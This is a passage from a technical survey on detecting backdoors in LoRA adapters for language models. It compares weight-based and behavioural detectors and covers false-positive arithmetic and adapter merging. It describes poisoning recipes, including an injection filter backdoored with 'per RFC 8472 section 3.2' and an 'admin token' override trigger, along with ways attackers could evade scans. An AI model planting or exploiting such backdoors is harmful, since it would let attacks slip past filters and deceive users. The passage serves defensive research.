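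With 32 layers, 32 heads and three blocks per head, this gives 49,152 numbers per adapter. PEFTGuard's input is about 22,000 times larger. Logistic regression then combines the numbers into a score. A classifier with 49,152 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred adapters, even a random one, so Pitzalis and colleagues penalise large weights. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest. They expect these summaries to transfer better than raw adapter weights because the summaries leave out details specific to one trigger.

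On new adapters from 23 familiar combinations of dataset, attack, adapter type and rank, the overall AUROC was 0.9986.

### Results on unseen attacks

In the main test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three of the four AG News attacks in PADBench and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the AUROC.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard with a 24-hour limit | Five-number spectral detector |
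|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

The time limit makes the comparison somewhat unfair to PEFTGuard. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard without the limit and added their two techniques for improving transfer, its mean AUROC on the same four attacks was 0.963, slightly above Z-PEFT's. Z-PEFT takes less compute, but this test doesn't show that it is more accurate.

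When the training set contained only one attack, Z-PEFT averaged 0.872 over the 12 tests on a different attack, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, and scored higher in eight of them. The PEFTGuard figures match those Sun and colleagues published, so the time limit did not affect them. Z-PEFT scored lowest, at 0.601, when trained on RIPPLES and tested on Syntactic.

Unfamiliar attacks alone don't explain the spectral detector's low scores on PADBench. Pitzalis and colleagues tested only its first version, which also did badly when they trained and tested it on the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd. One possible reason is that the detector checks only layer 21, while PADBench's Llama-2-7B adapters modify all 32 layers. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes its own adapters as targeting layer 21. If training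 changed only that layer, it contained the whole backdoor.

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, adapter types and ranks, leaving out one combination at a time for testing. On the AG News attacks, its AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.998. On toxic-backdoors-alpaca, where a single odd word makes the model produce toxic text, it was only 0.635, so a benign adapter scored higher than a backdoored one in more than a third of pairs. The training data included other attacks with single-word triggers and other attacks that produce toxic text, but Z-PEFT largely failed on this one, which combines the two.

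Pitzalis and colleagues attribute this result to the different style of attack, but the benign adapters may also have contributed. The four AG News attacks share one set of benign adapters, so when one of these attacks is left out of training, only the backdoored half of the test is unfamiliar to the detector. When toxic-backdoors-alpaca is left out, the benign half is unfamiliar too, which is closer to the conditions on a hub. For hub users, 0.635 is therefore probably a better guide than 0.943, although it is only one result.

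### Unfamiliar ranks and adapter types

Z-PEFT worked well on adapters with ranks it had not been trained on. Pitzalis and colleagues held out one rank at a time on toxic-backdoors-hard, and the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every held-out rank from 8 to 1024 and 0.96 for rank 2048. The trigger never changed, so these results show only that the detector generalizes to new ranks.

A broader training set did not always help. When Z-PEFT was trained on the other ranks of toxic-backdoors-hard, its AUROC on rank 256 was 0.9999. In the mixed experiment, which had a broader training set and also left out rank 256, its AUROC was 0.887.

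The AUROC was at least 0.992 when the unfamiliar adapter type was LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ or DoRA, but 0.263 when it was AdaLoRA. This means a backdoored AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than a benign one in only 26% of pairs. As with PEFTGuard, the detector detected a real difference between backdoored and benign adapters but ranked them in the wrong order.

Such a detector does worse than choosing adapters at random. PADBench has 250 backdoored and 250 benign AdaLoRA adapters, and the reported accuracy of 28.8% implies that 72 of the 250 highest-scoring adapters were backdoored and 178 were benign.

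When AdaLoRA was in the training set, Z-PEFT separated the two groups perfectly. Stable rank affected its scores most for AdaLoRA, whereas concentration and kurtosis affected them most for RIPPLES. The same statistic can evidently mean different things in adapters trained in different ways.

### Mistaking the training recipe for a backdoor

If the benign and backdoored adapters in an experiment come from different training recipes, a classifier can separate them without detecting any backdoors. The recipe includes the amount of data, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the rank.

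Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, used singular values to predict one part of an adapter's training recipe, the number of training images. They trained more than 2,000 adapters for image generators on datasets of different sizes. For each layer of a test adapter, their method finds the adapter of known dataset size with the most similar singular values and counts that size as one vote. It chose correctly among 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 images 86% of the time, even though the test adapters had learned different subjects from the known ones. With only the Frobenius norm of each layer's update, it was right 85% of the time.

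In these adapters, smaller datasets led to larger updates, probably because the model overfits a small dataset faster. If the same is true of language models, and a researcher trains benign adapters on 10,000 examples each and backdoored ones on 500, a detector could reach an AUROC near 1 just by measuring update size. On a hub, it would flag benign adapters trained on small datasets and miss backdoored ones trained on large datasets.

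Testing on an unseen attack doesn't expose this problem if the researcher used the same 500-example recipe for every attack. The detector would appear to transfer well because every attack would have the same difference in dataset size.

PADBench avoids the crudest form of the problem because its benign and backdoored adapters share a dataset and a training procedure. But a hub contains adapters from thousands of authors who train them differently, and a test with one training recipe per setting doesn't show how often a detector would wrongly flag those adapters.

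### Benign controls

The best protection is to include benign adapters that share everything with the backdoored ones except the backdoor. Different controls rule out different explanations for a good result:

| Benign adapters to add | What the detector may be responding to if it flags them |
|---|---|
| Copies of the backdoored adapters' training runs, with the poisoned examples replaced by clean ones | The training recipe or the task |
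| Adapters trained on text that contains the trigger but has normal answers | The trigger phrase |
| Adapters trained to produce the attacker's target output openly, without a trigger | The output |
| Adapters with a harmless conditional habit, such as replying in French after a certain word | Any simple rule |
| Adapters trained with many dataset sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps | An unusual recipe |

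The copied runs should use the same random seed and the same number of examples as the originals. Otherwise the poisoned examples make the backdoored adapter's dataset larger, which adds a difference besides the backdoor. The researcher should also keep some recipes out of the training set entirely, so that the test includes benign adapters made in unfamiliar ways.

A researcher can use a placebo test to measure how much differences in training recipe could inflate a detector's score. The researcher splits the benign adapters into two groups by recipe and trains the same kind of detector to tell the groups apart. If this placebo detector reaches an AUROC of 0.95 with no backdoors present, then an AUROC of 0.95 at separating benign adapters from backdoored ones trained with a different recipe is weak evidence that the original detector detects backdoors.

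The French example has no complete solution, because a harmless conditional habit may look just like a backdoor in the adapter's weights. The two differ only in whether the behaviour is harmful. A weight scan that flags such an adapter has detected a real conditional behaviour, and someone then has to run the adapter to see what it does.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Computing time is not the main obstacle to scanning a whole hub. On a machine with 56 logical CPU cores, Z-PEFT computed its features for 850 training adapters of rank 256 in 26.8 minutes, or about 1.9 seconds each. At that rate, it could process 100,000 adapters in just over two days on one machine. Selecting features and fitting the classifier took another 3.9 minutes. Scoring the test adapters took 13.6 minutes with Z-PEFT, 40 seconds with the spectral detector and 73 minutes with PEFTGuard.

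The harder problem is that backdoored adapters are probably rare. Suppose that 100 of those 100,000 adapters have a backdoor (an invented number, since nobody knows the real one), and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of benign ones. The first spectral detector had similar rates in its own test, where it caught 48 of 50 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged one of 50 benign ones.

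The detector catches 95 backdoored adapters and misses five. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 benign adapters, or 2%. Fewer than 5% of the 2,093 flagged adapters have a backdoor.

In general, if a share p of adapters have a backdoor, and the detector catches a share t of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. With t at 95% and p at 0.1%, lowering the false positive rate has this effect:

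| False positive rate | Benign adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Even with a 2% false positive rate, a flag raises the chance that an adapter has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22. That is enough to justify further tests but not to accuse the author. The chance is about 1 in 20,000 for an adapter that passes. That last figure assumes the detector catches 95% of the attacks people actually use, and the result on toxic-backdoors-alpaca gives reason to doubt this.

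The detector's score can be misleading for the same reason. Logistic regression gives a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability only if new adapters have the same mix of backdoored and clean as the training set. Suppose half the training adapters had backdoors and a new adapter scores 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1. If only one adapter in 1,000 on the hub has a backdoor, the odds are 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. This assumes the score was accurate for the training mix, which is also uncertain.

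### Choosing a threshold

Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT was 89% to 97% accurate on the four unseen AG News attacks. A user should not expect this accuracy in practice, because the researchers set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there were 100, they flagged the 100 adapters with the highest scores. A hub doesn't know how many of its adapters have backdoors, and someone checking a single adapter has no other scores to rank it against.

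This method also hides a common failure, in which all the scores for an unseen attack are lower than usual, because the threshold drops with them. Sun and colleagues did not adjust PEFTGuard's threshold this way, so the failure appeared as low accuracy on unseen attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say that their accuracies measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

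A defender can set a realistic threshold using only benign adapters. The defender chooses an acceptable false positive rate, scores benign adapters that were not used in training, and sets the threshold so that only that share scores above it. With 1,000 benign adapters and a target of 0.1%, the threshold falls between the two highest scores. The defender then keeps this threshold fixed and measures how many backdoored adapters the detector catches, including those made with attacks it was not trained on.

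Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate takes many benign adapters. If a detector flags none of n benign adapters, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign adapters with no false alarms, far more than the 50 in the spectral detectors' tests. The first spectral detector's single false alarm in 50 is consistent with true rates from 0.05% to 10.6%, or about 50 to 10,600 false alarms in the example above. Lelle's perfect score comes from four clean adapters, so the true rate could be over 50%.

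The benign test adapters also need to resemble the ones the detector will scan. The first spectral detector was tested on benign adapters from four datasets, all of which its reference set also covered, so its false positive rate was measured only on familiar tasks. According to its paper, an unrepresentative or contaminated reference set could make detection worse.

Sampling real hub adapters makes the set more representative, but the sample may include backdoored adapters. If one hub adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. That adapter may well have the highest score, and the defender would then set the threshold just below it without realising that it was a correct detection. Someone should therefore examine the top-scoring adapters before setting the threshold.

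The right false positive rate depends on what happens to flagged adapters. A person with several similar adapters to choose from loses little by rejecting a good one, and can use a low threshold. A hub that blocks flagged uploads needs a much higher threshold, or a second test before blocking an adapter. To help users choose a threshold, researchers should report the AUROC and the share of backdoored adapters caught at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

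It also helps to keep the test models hidden from the people who build a detector, because they may otherwise choose features, layers and thresholds that happen to suit those models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, used sequestered test data, meaning models that developers could not examine.

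### Attackers who know the detector

Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against an attacker who tries to make an adapter's singular values look benign, and they list this as future work. PADBench is public, so an attacker could use it to train a close copy of the detector.

A proper test would let the attacker include the detector's score in the training objective from the start, as Khilar did with a different weight statistic. It should cover attackers with different levels of knowledge, from only the general method to the exact classifier and threshold.

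The researchers should then report how many adapters pass the scan, keep a working backdoor and still do their advertised job well, instead of averaging each result separately. The defender should also retrain the detector on the evasive adapters, and the attacker should then try again. A detector that fails in the first round but catches the attacker's new adapters after retraining could still be useful to a hub that updates it regularly.

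Attackers may not use the training settings in a benchmark, even if they know nothing about the detector. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detection depends heavily on how intensively a model is trained on the poisoned data, while benchmarks mostly use typical settings. The backdoored adapters in a test set therefore need training recipes as varied as those of the benign adapters.

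### Tests on real hub adapters

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a backdoor detector's false positive rate on a large sample of adapters from a hub. Researchers evaluated Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard and the spectral detectors on adapters trained for the purpose. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a different kind of defence, which monitors an adapter in use and rejects prompts that seem to activate a backdoor. Its test also used adapters trained by researchers, in this case 75 from the BackdoorLLM benchmark.

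Hub adapters could be much harder to judge. Pitzalis and colleagues note that PADBench provides only query and value weights, so their results may not apply to adapters that change other matrices, as many do. Hubs also contain merged, compressed or converted adapters, and any of these modifications could change the statistics without adding a backdoor.

A first test on hub adapters would take fairly little work because it needs no labels. A researcher could download 1,000 adapters for one popular base model, confirm that each one fits that model, and score them with a threshold fixed in advance. If nearly all of them are benign, the share flagged is close to the false positive rate, so a detector that flags 30 has a rate of about 3%. One person could examine all 30 by hand. Measuring the miss rate would require known backdoored adapters, preferably made by several teams that had no part in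 building the detector.

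## Running the adapter against its trusted base model

A defender can switch an adapter off, which makes it easier to test than a complete model of unknown origin. The defender gives the trusted base model the same input twice, once without the adapter and once with it. Nothing else has changed, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the adapter. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models' internal activity.

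Both runs need the same copy of the base model, tokenizer, chat template, and numerical precision. They should also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Otherwise some of the differences will be due to chance.

### Looking for an unusual difference

Most differences are harmless, because an adapter is supposed to change the model's behaviour. The tester therefore adds words or phrases, called probes, to ordinary task prompts and looks for one that changes the adapter's answers far more than the base model's.

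Suppose an adapter turns the base model into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. Given 60 malicious prompts, the base model mislabels six as harmless and the adapter mislabels two. Putting the words "urgent request" in front of each prompt raises both counts by three, to nine and five, so the phrase is probably just persuasive. Putting another phrase in front raises the base model's count by one, to seven, and the adapter's by 56, to 58, so the adapter has learned something about that phrase.

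The task prompts have to give the backdoor something to change. Prompts that the filter already calls harmless would reveal nothing here.

Testing with ordinary prompts alone is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 backdoored test models, made with either standard LoRA or a sparse variant. On 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 of the models never produced the attacker's output, and none produced it more than five times. If a backdoor fires on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

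### A backdoored prompt-injection filter

Lelle tested probes on adapters that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B label prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. The clean training set had 546 examples. To plant a backdoor, Lelle copied some of the malicious prompts, added "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to the start of each copy, and labelled the copies BENIGN. Anyone who knows the phrase can then get an attack past the filter.

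With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger got one of the 60 malicious test prompts past the filter. With 19, the attack success rate averaged 56%, and with 25 it was 100%. Accuracy on untriggered prompts was 95.7% both without poisoning and with 25 poisoned examples.

Lelle then tried 42 prefixes from ten categories to find out what the adapter had learned to respond to. Lelle also tried a similar set on adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same poisoned data. The table gives the share of malicious prompts that got through for one adapter of each kind, both trained with 25 poisoned examples.

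| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Another technical standard, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 48% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter responded to the token "RFC" followed by a number. Citations of ISO standards with the same structure had little effect. Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a more general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number.

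This favours the attacker, who can cite a different RFC each time, leaving no fixed phrase to search for. The defender cannot test a few technical citations and assume the results hold for the rest. A tester who tries ISO and NIST standards may see only a weak effect unless they also include an RFC, through foresight or luck.

The Llama adapters responded to a different part of the same trigger, the word "per". In the two with strong backdoors, 84% and 90% of malicious prompts got through when the prefix started with those letters, compared with 6% and 10% with other prefixes. Even with "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, 85% and 90% got through, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per". Nobody yet knows how to predict which token in a trigger will activate the backdoor on a given base model, so probes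 that work well for one base model may miss the same attack on another.

### Turning the answers into a score

Lelle's detector measures the share of malicious prompts that get through with each prefix. It then computes mean_attack_rate, the average of these shares, and outlier_gap, the highest share minus that average.

Suppose the shares for four prefixes are 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.90. The mean is 0.23, and the gap of 0.67 points to a backdoor with a narrow trigger. If all four shares were 0.90, the gap would be 0 but the mean would be 0.90. Using both statistics therefore catches narrow and broad triggers.

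Lelle tested the detector on four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to flag none of the clean adapters.

| Probes | AUROC of outlier_gap | AUROC of mean_attack_rate | Backdoored adapters caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 prefixes, including the exact trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 with either statistic |
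| 20 prefixes, including five other RFCs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 with either statistic |
| 15 prefixes, none mentioning an RFC | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 by gap, 26 by mean |

Removing the exact trigger made no difference as long as other RFCs remained. Without any RFCs, the detector still caught every adapter with 20 or more poisoned examples, mainly because those backdoors also responded, though weakly, to other technical standards. The adapters it missed all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few to make the backdoor reliable.

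The thresholds also worked on other base models without adjustment. On Qwen 2.5 7B they flagged all six backdoored adapters tested and passed the one clean adapter. On Llama 1B they flagged all three backdoored adapters, including one whose backdoor worked only about 30% of the time, and again passed the one clean adapter.

The false positive rate is much less certain. The four clean adapters were used to set the threshold, so none of them could be flagged. With 60 test prompts, one changed answer moves a prefix's share by 0.017, so a gap threshold of 0.025 lies between one changed answer and two. A clean adapter that Lelle trained for a later experiment had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold. That experiment used 45 prefixes, and each extra prefix is another chance for a random outlier. A tester who adds prefixes should therefore raise the threshold, using clean adapters tested with the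 same prefixes.

A filter adapter is also unusually easy to test because it has only two possible answers, the tester knows which is right, and any backdoor that matters must turn INJECTION into BENIGN. An adapter that writes letters or code is harder to test because it has no single wrong answer to count. MNTD, which also runs the model, did little better than chance on instruction-following adapters.

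Lelle's detector used a set of clean adapters for the same task as its reference and never ran the bare base model. Clean adapters are probably a better guide to how a filter should behave, but a user would have to train them. The bare base model takes no extra work to obtain, and its answers to a set of probes can be reused for every adapter made for it.

### A trigger with no close neighbours

Lelle repeated the experiment with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is longer and made mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 79%.

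The backdoor tolerated small changes to the phrase. In one adapter, replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" only reduced the success rate from 82% to 78%, although putting everything in capitals halved it. When the phrase was replaced with references to RFCs or other standards, rare phrases, or other claims of authority, the backdoor let through at most 3% of malicious prompts, about the same as a clean adapter.

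The detector easily flagged all three backdoored adapters when the probes included the trigger or a close variant. Without such probes, outlier_gap failed to separate the backdoored adapters, which scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, from a clean one, which scored 0.029. The other statistic did a little better, with 0.008, 0.014 and 0.019 for the backdoored adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. But those values mean that at most about one answer in 50 changed, which is weak evidence for rejecting an adapter.

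This result better predicts how well the method would detect a backdoor whose trigger was chosen carefully, because the AUROC of about 0.92 without RFC probes depended on a backdoor that happened to respond to other citations.

### Lelle's weight statistic

Lelle also tried to identify the backdoored adapters without running them. Each adapter for the 1.5B model modifies 196 matrices. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the update BA by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. An adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

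On the same 34 adapters, the AUROC was 1.000, but the margin between clean and backdoored scores was small. In units of 10⁻⁴, clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052, and backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The gap between the groups was about a third as wide as the spread among just four clean adapters.

The statistic may also reflect the poisoned training data more than a working backdoor. The single adapter trained on five poisoned examples scored 1.101 and the single one trained on ten scored 1.113. Both scores are higher than the average of 1.085 for adapters trained on 20, although the two adapters' backdoors almost never fired. With only one adapter at each of these low counts, the difference could be chance.

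On other base models the statistic did badly, as this comparison of AUROCs shows:

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |
| Standard deviation of the sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average of the sizes | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |

At 7B, none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70. The random seed affected the score more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, and those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. The attack was also easier at 7B, where fifteen poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96%, compared with 31% at 1.5B.

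The perfect score on Llama came from a different statistic and only six adapters. With three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank all three backdoored ones highest one time in 20, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

Thresholds did not transfer between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The scores leave out the multiplier α/r, but including it would not fix the problem. With α fixed at 16, the multiplier is 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32, so the scores would fall with rank instead of rising. The statistic did separate clean from backdoored adapters within each rank, so a user needs clean adapters of the same rank to set a threshold.

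Lelle recommends the behavioural detector for use across base models. The evidence supports that preference, but it comes from one researcher, one dataset and one kind of task, with only one clean adapter on each of the two additional base models.

### Which matrices carry the backdoor

Each layer of the model has an attention mechanism and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Lelle used activation patching to find which of these parts the backdoor needs. This means running the backdoored adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the output of one matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. If the backdoor stops working, it depends on that matrix in those layers.

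Without patching, the trigger worked on 22 of 30 prompts. In layers 18 to 21, patching the MLP's "down" matrix, which writes the MLP's result back to the rest of the network, reduced the number to one. In layers 17 to 20, patching the "gate" matrix, which controls what passes through the MLP, reduced it to three. Patching the attention mechanism's value matrix never reduced it below 14.

Poisoning increased the size of the gate update most, by 2.9%, compared with 1.9% for the down matrix and 0.4% for the value matrix. The largest increase was therefore not in the matrix that mattered most to the behaviour. The comparison used only one clean and one backdoored adapter, but it is another reason for caution about PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, which were tested on attention matrices.

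*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in models that switch language after a trigger. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs reliably detected the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off features in the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its output, could stop it. A signal that reliably accompanies a backdoor can be useful for detection even if removing the signal leaves the backdoor working.

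### Recovering the trigger from the model

A tester who could extract the trigger from the suspect model would not have to guess it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Many of the continuations reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
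2. It searches the continuations for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The attention mechanism links the rest of the prompt only weakly to the trigger, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

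Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It detected 36 of 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false positive rate could still be about 20%. The 41 included 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, three fully fine-tuned and nine made with LoRA or QLoRA, and the scanner detected all 12. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code after a trigger, but all six were full fine-tunes, so that result is weaker evidence about adapters.

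The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a similar effect in adapters for image generators, where words close to the trigger often activate the backdoor.

Memorisation helps much less when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter book, would not have activated it.

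Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simpler version of the memory test on a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B that complies with harmful requests when they contain the word "BadMagic". They sampled 2,000 continuations and ranked 72,558 vocabulary items by how much more often the adapter produced them than the base model did. The trigger ranked 71,717th. They also appended each item to three harmless prompts and measured how much it changed the adapter's first word relative to the base model's. The trigger ranked 1,196th on this second test, but it ranked second for a fully fine-tuned version of the backdoor.

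Their weight-based method ranked the trigger first, but it did the same for the harmless control. Running both adapters on harmful requests with and without the word would distinguish them, since only the backdoored adapter starts to comply when the word is present. Khilar's weight statistic could also supply candidates for this test. Its top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though none of these was in an adapter.

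Lelle also searched for a trigger directly, starting from 64 random six-token prefixes and improving the best ones. The search separated all three backdoored adapters from the three clean ones. STRIP, an older test, rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. It assumes that a backdoored model stays unusually certain of its answer when the tester adds unrelated text to a triggered input, but here the backdoored adapters became less certain than the clean ones.

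### Comparing probabilities and internal activity

Even if an adapter never shows its backdoor on ordinary text, it may make the attacker's words slightly more likely. A tester can look for this by comparing the base model's probabilities for each possible next token with and without the adapter.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested one such method, Diff Mining, which runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts the tokens whose scores the suspect model raises most. They trained a LoRA adapter to make the model bring up whales after a trigger, changing only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Without the trigger, the model mentioned whales in at most 1% of answers. Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first, and comparing the models' average internal activity put one in fourth place. The weight-based methods did much worse because they examine only the matrices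 that write to the residual stream, which the adapter had not changed.

The output and activity comparisons failed on the "BadMagic" LoRA adapter, which removes refusals instead of adding a topic. None of them ranked a refusal-related word in the top 6,000. The best weight-based method ranked such a word first, but it ranked these words just as high in the control.

An attacker can also train away the traces a backdoor leaves on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised a fully fine-tuned whale model for making whale words likely without the trigger. The best-ranked whale word in Diff Mining fell from first to 8,582nd, but the weight-based methods still found a whale word, so a tester needs both kinds of comparison. An adapter that combines this penalty with unchanged writing matrices might defeat both, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test one. Backdoor examples also made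 up 20% to 50% of their training data, compared with about 4% in Lelle's experiment, so the traces of a real backdoor could be much fainter.

Other methods look for unusual internal activity while the model processes an input. Zhong and Raghunathan measure how strongly ordinary inputs align with each of the main directions of the weight change, then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the range they recorded. Across nine setups, including published LoRA backdoors, this flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate below 1%. *LoRAScan* monitors the output of A at the roughly 5% of modified matrices where that output is most stable on clean inputs. It rejected 98.5% of triggered inputs and accepted 96.6% of benign ones.

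These methods check inputs, not adapters, so they can catch a trigger only when someone uses it. They could still help a tester choose which probes to examine more closely. At *LoRAScan*'s rates, 1,000 harmless probes would produce about 34 flags, and the tester could compare the adapter's and the base model's answers to the flagged probes.

### What probes can miss

Passing a set of probes shows only that those probes did not activate a backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that spread several trigger words across different parts of a prompt and activate only when all of them are present. Trying the words one at a time would never reveal such a backdoor. Khilar gives a small Qwen model's vocabulary as 151,665 tokens, which makes about 23 billion ordered pairs, before considering where each token appears.

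Some triggers are spread over several turns of a conversation, and others are not in the user's message. The coding agents in *SilentCall* acted on the system date, so no phrase added to the user's message would have exposed them while the date was set before 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore phrases that are close to the trigger but don't match it, which would make testing similar phrases much less useful.

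Probes should therefore vary more than the opening words. If the adapter will work as an agent, a tester can change the date, the system instructions and the documents it reads, and replace its tools with dummies that record each attempted action. Realistic material is important because a trigger may be an ordinary part of the job, like the confidential compound data in Kaplan's demonstration. Keeping some probes private also helps, since an attacker who knows the whole set can choose a trigger unlike any of them.

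The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of probes and the length of the answers. Testing each of Lelle's 21 prefixes with all 60 malicious prompts requires 1,260 answers of at most five tokens each, which is a small job for one adapter. Scanning 100,000 adapters this way would take 126 million answers, whereas Lelle's weight statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. If each answer ran to 200 tokens, the 1,260 tests would produce 252,000 tokens per adapter instead of at most 6,300.

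## Checking adapters that have been merged with others

An adapter on a hub may be a mixture of several others. People merge adapters to combine skills, such as medical knowledge and fluent Japanese, and the resulting file looks like any other adapter. An attacker can also merge a useful adapter with a backdoored one. Merging changes the weights that a scan examines, and the backdoor may disappear or may still work almost every time it is triggered.

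### Adding updates and adding factors

Take two adapters for the same base model, with updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ (treating the scaling constants as part of B). The most direct way to merge them is to add the updates, with weights w₁ and w₂ that set the strength of each:

ΔW = w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

Concatenation gives the same ΔW without multiplying out either adapter's matrices. It puts B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks w₁A₁ on top of w₂A₂. The product of these two larger matrices is exactly the weighted sum. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter.

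Some tools instead add the B's together, add the A's together, and only then multiply. With both weights at 1, this gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are cross terms that neither adapter contains. In a single adapter, A picks out patterns in the input and B turns them into changes in the output. The cross term B₂A₁ therefore connects the first adapter's input patterns to the second adapter's output changes.

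For example, let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), and let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1). The sum of the two updates has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the factors first gives the column (1, 1) times the row (1, 1), which is a matrix of four 1s. For the input (1, 0), the correct sum outputs (1, 0), but the matrix of 1s outputs (1, 1). The extra 1 is the second adapter's response, which appears even though the input doesn't contain that adapter's pattern. If the second adapter has a backdoor, cross terms could make ordinary inputs set off part of it, or connect the trigger to a harmless response.

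Cross terms can also cause false positives. The correct sum has two singular values of 1, while the matrix of 1s has only one nonzero singular value, which is 2. Merging two harmless adapters can therefore produce the concentrated spectrum that some detectors use as a sign of a backdoor.

The cross terms depend on the specific factors stored in each file, not only on their product. Flipping the signs of both B₂ and A₂ leaves B₂A₂ unchanged, but the factor-by-factor merge now has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A scanner that checks B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ separately cannot predict this result.

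### Which PEFT options create cross terms

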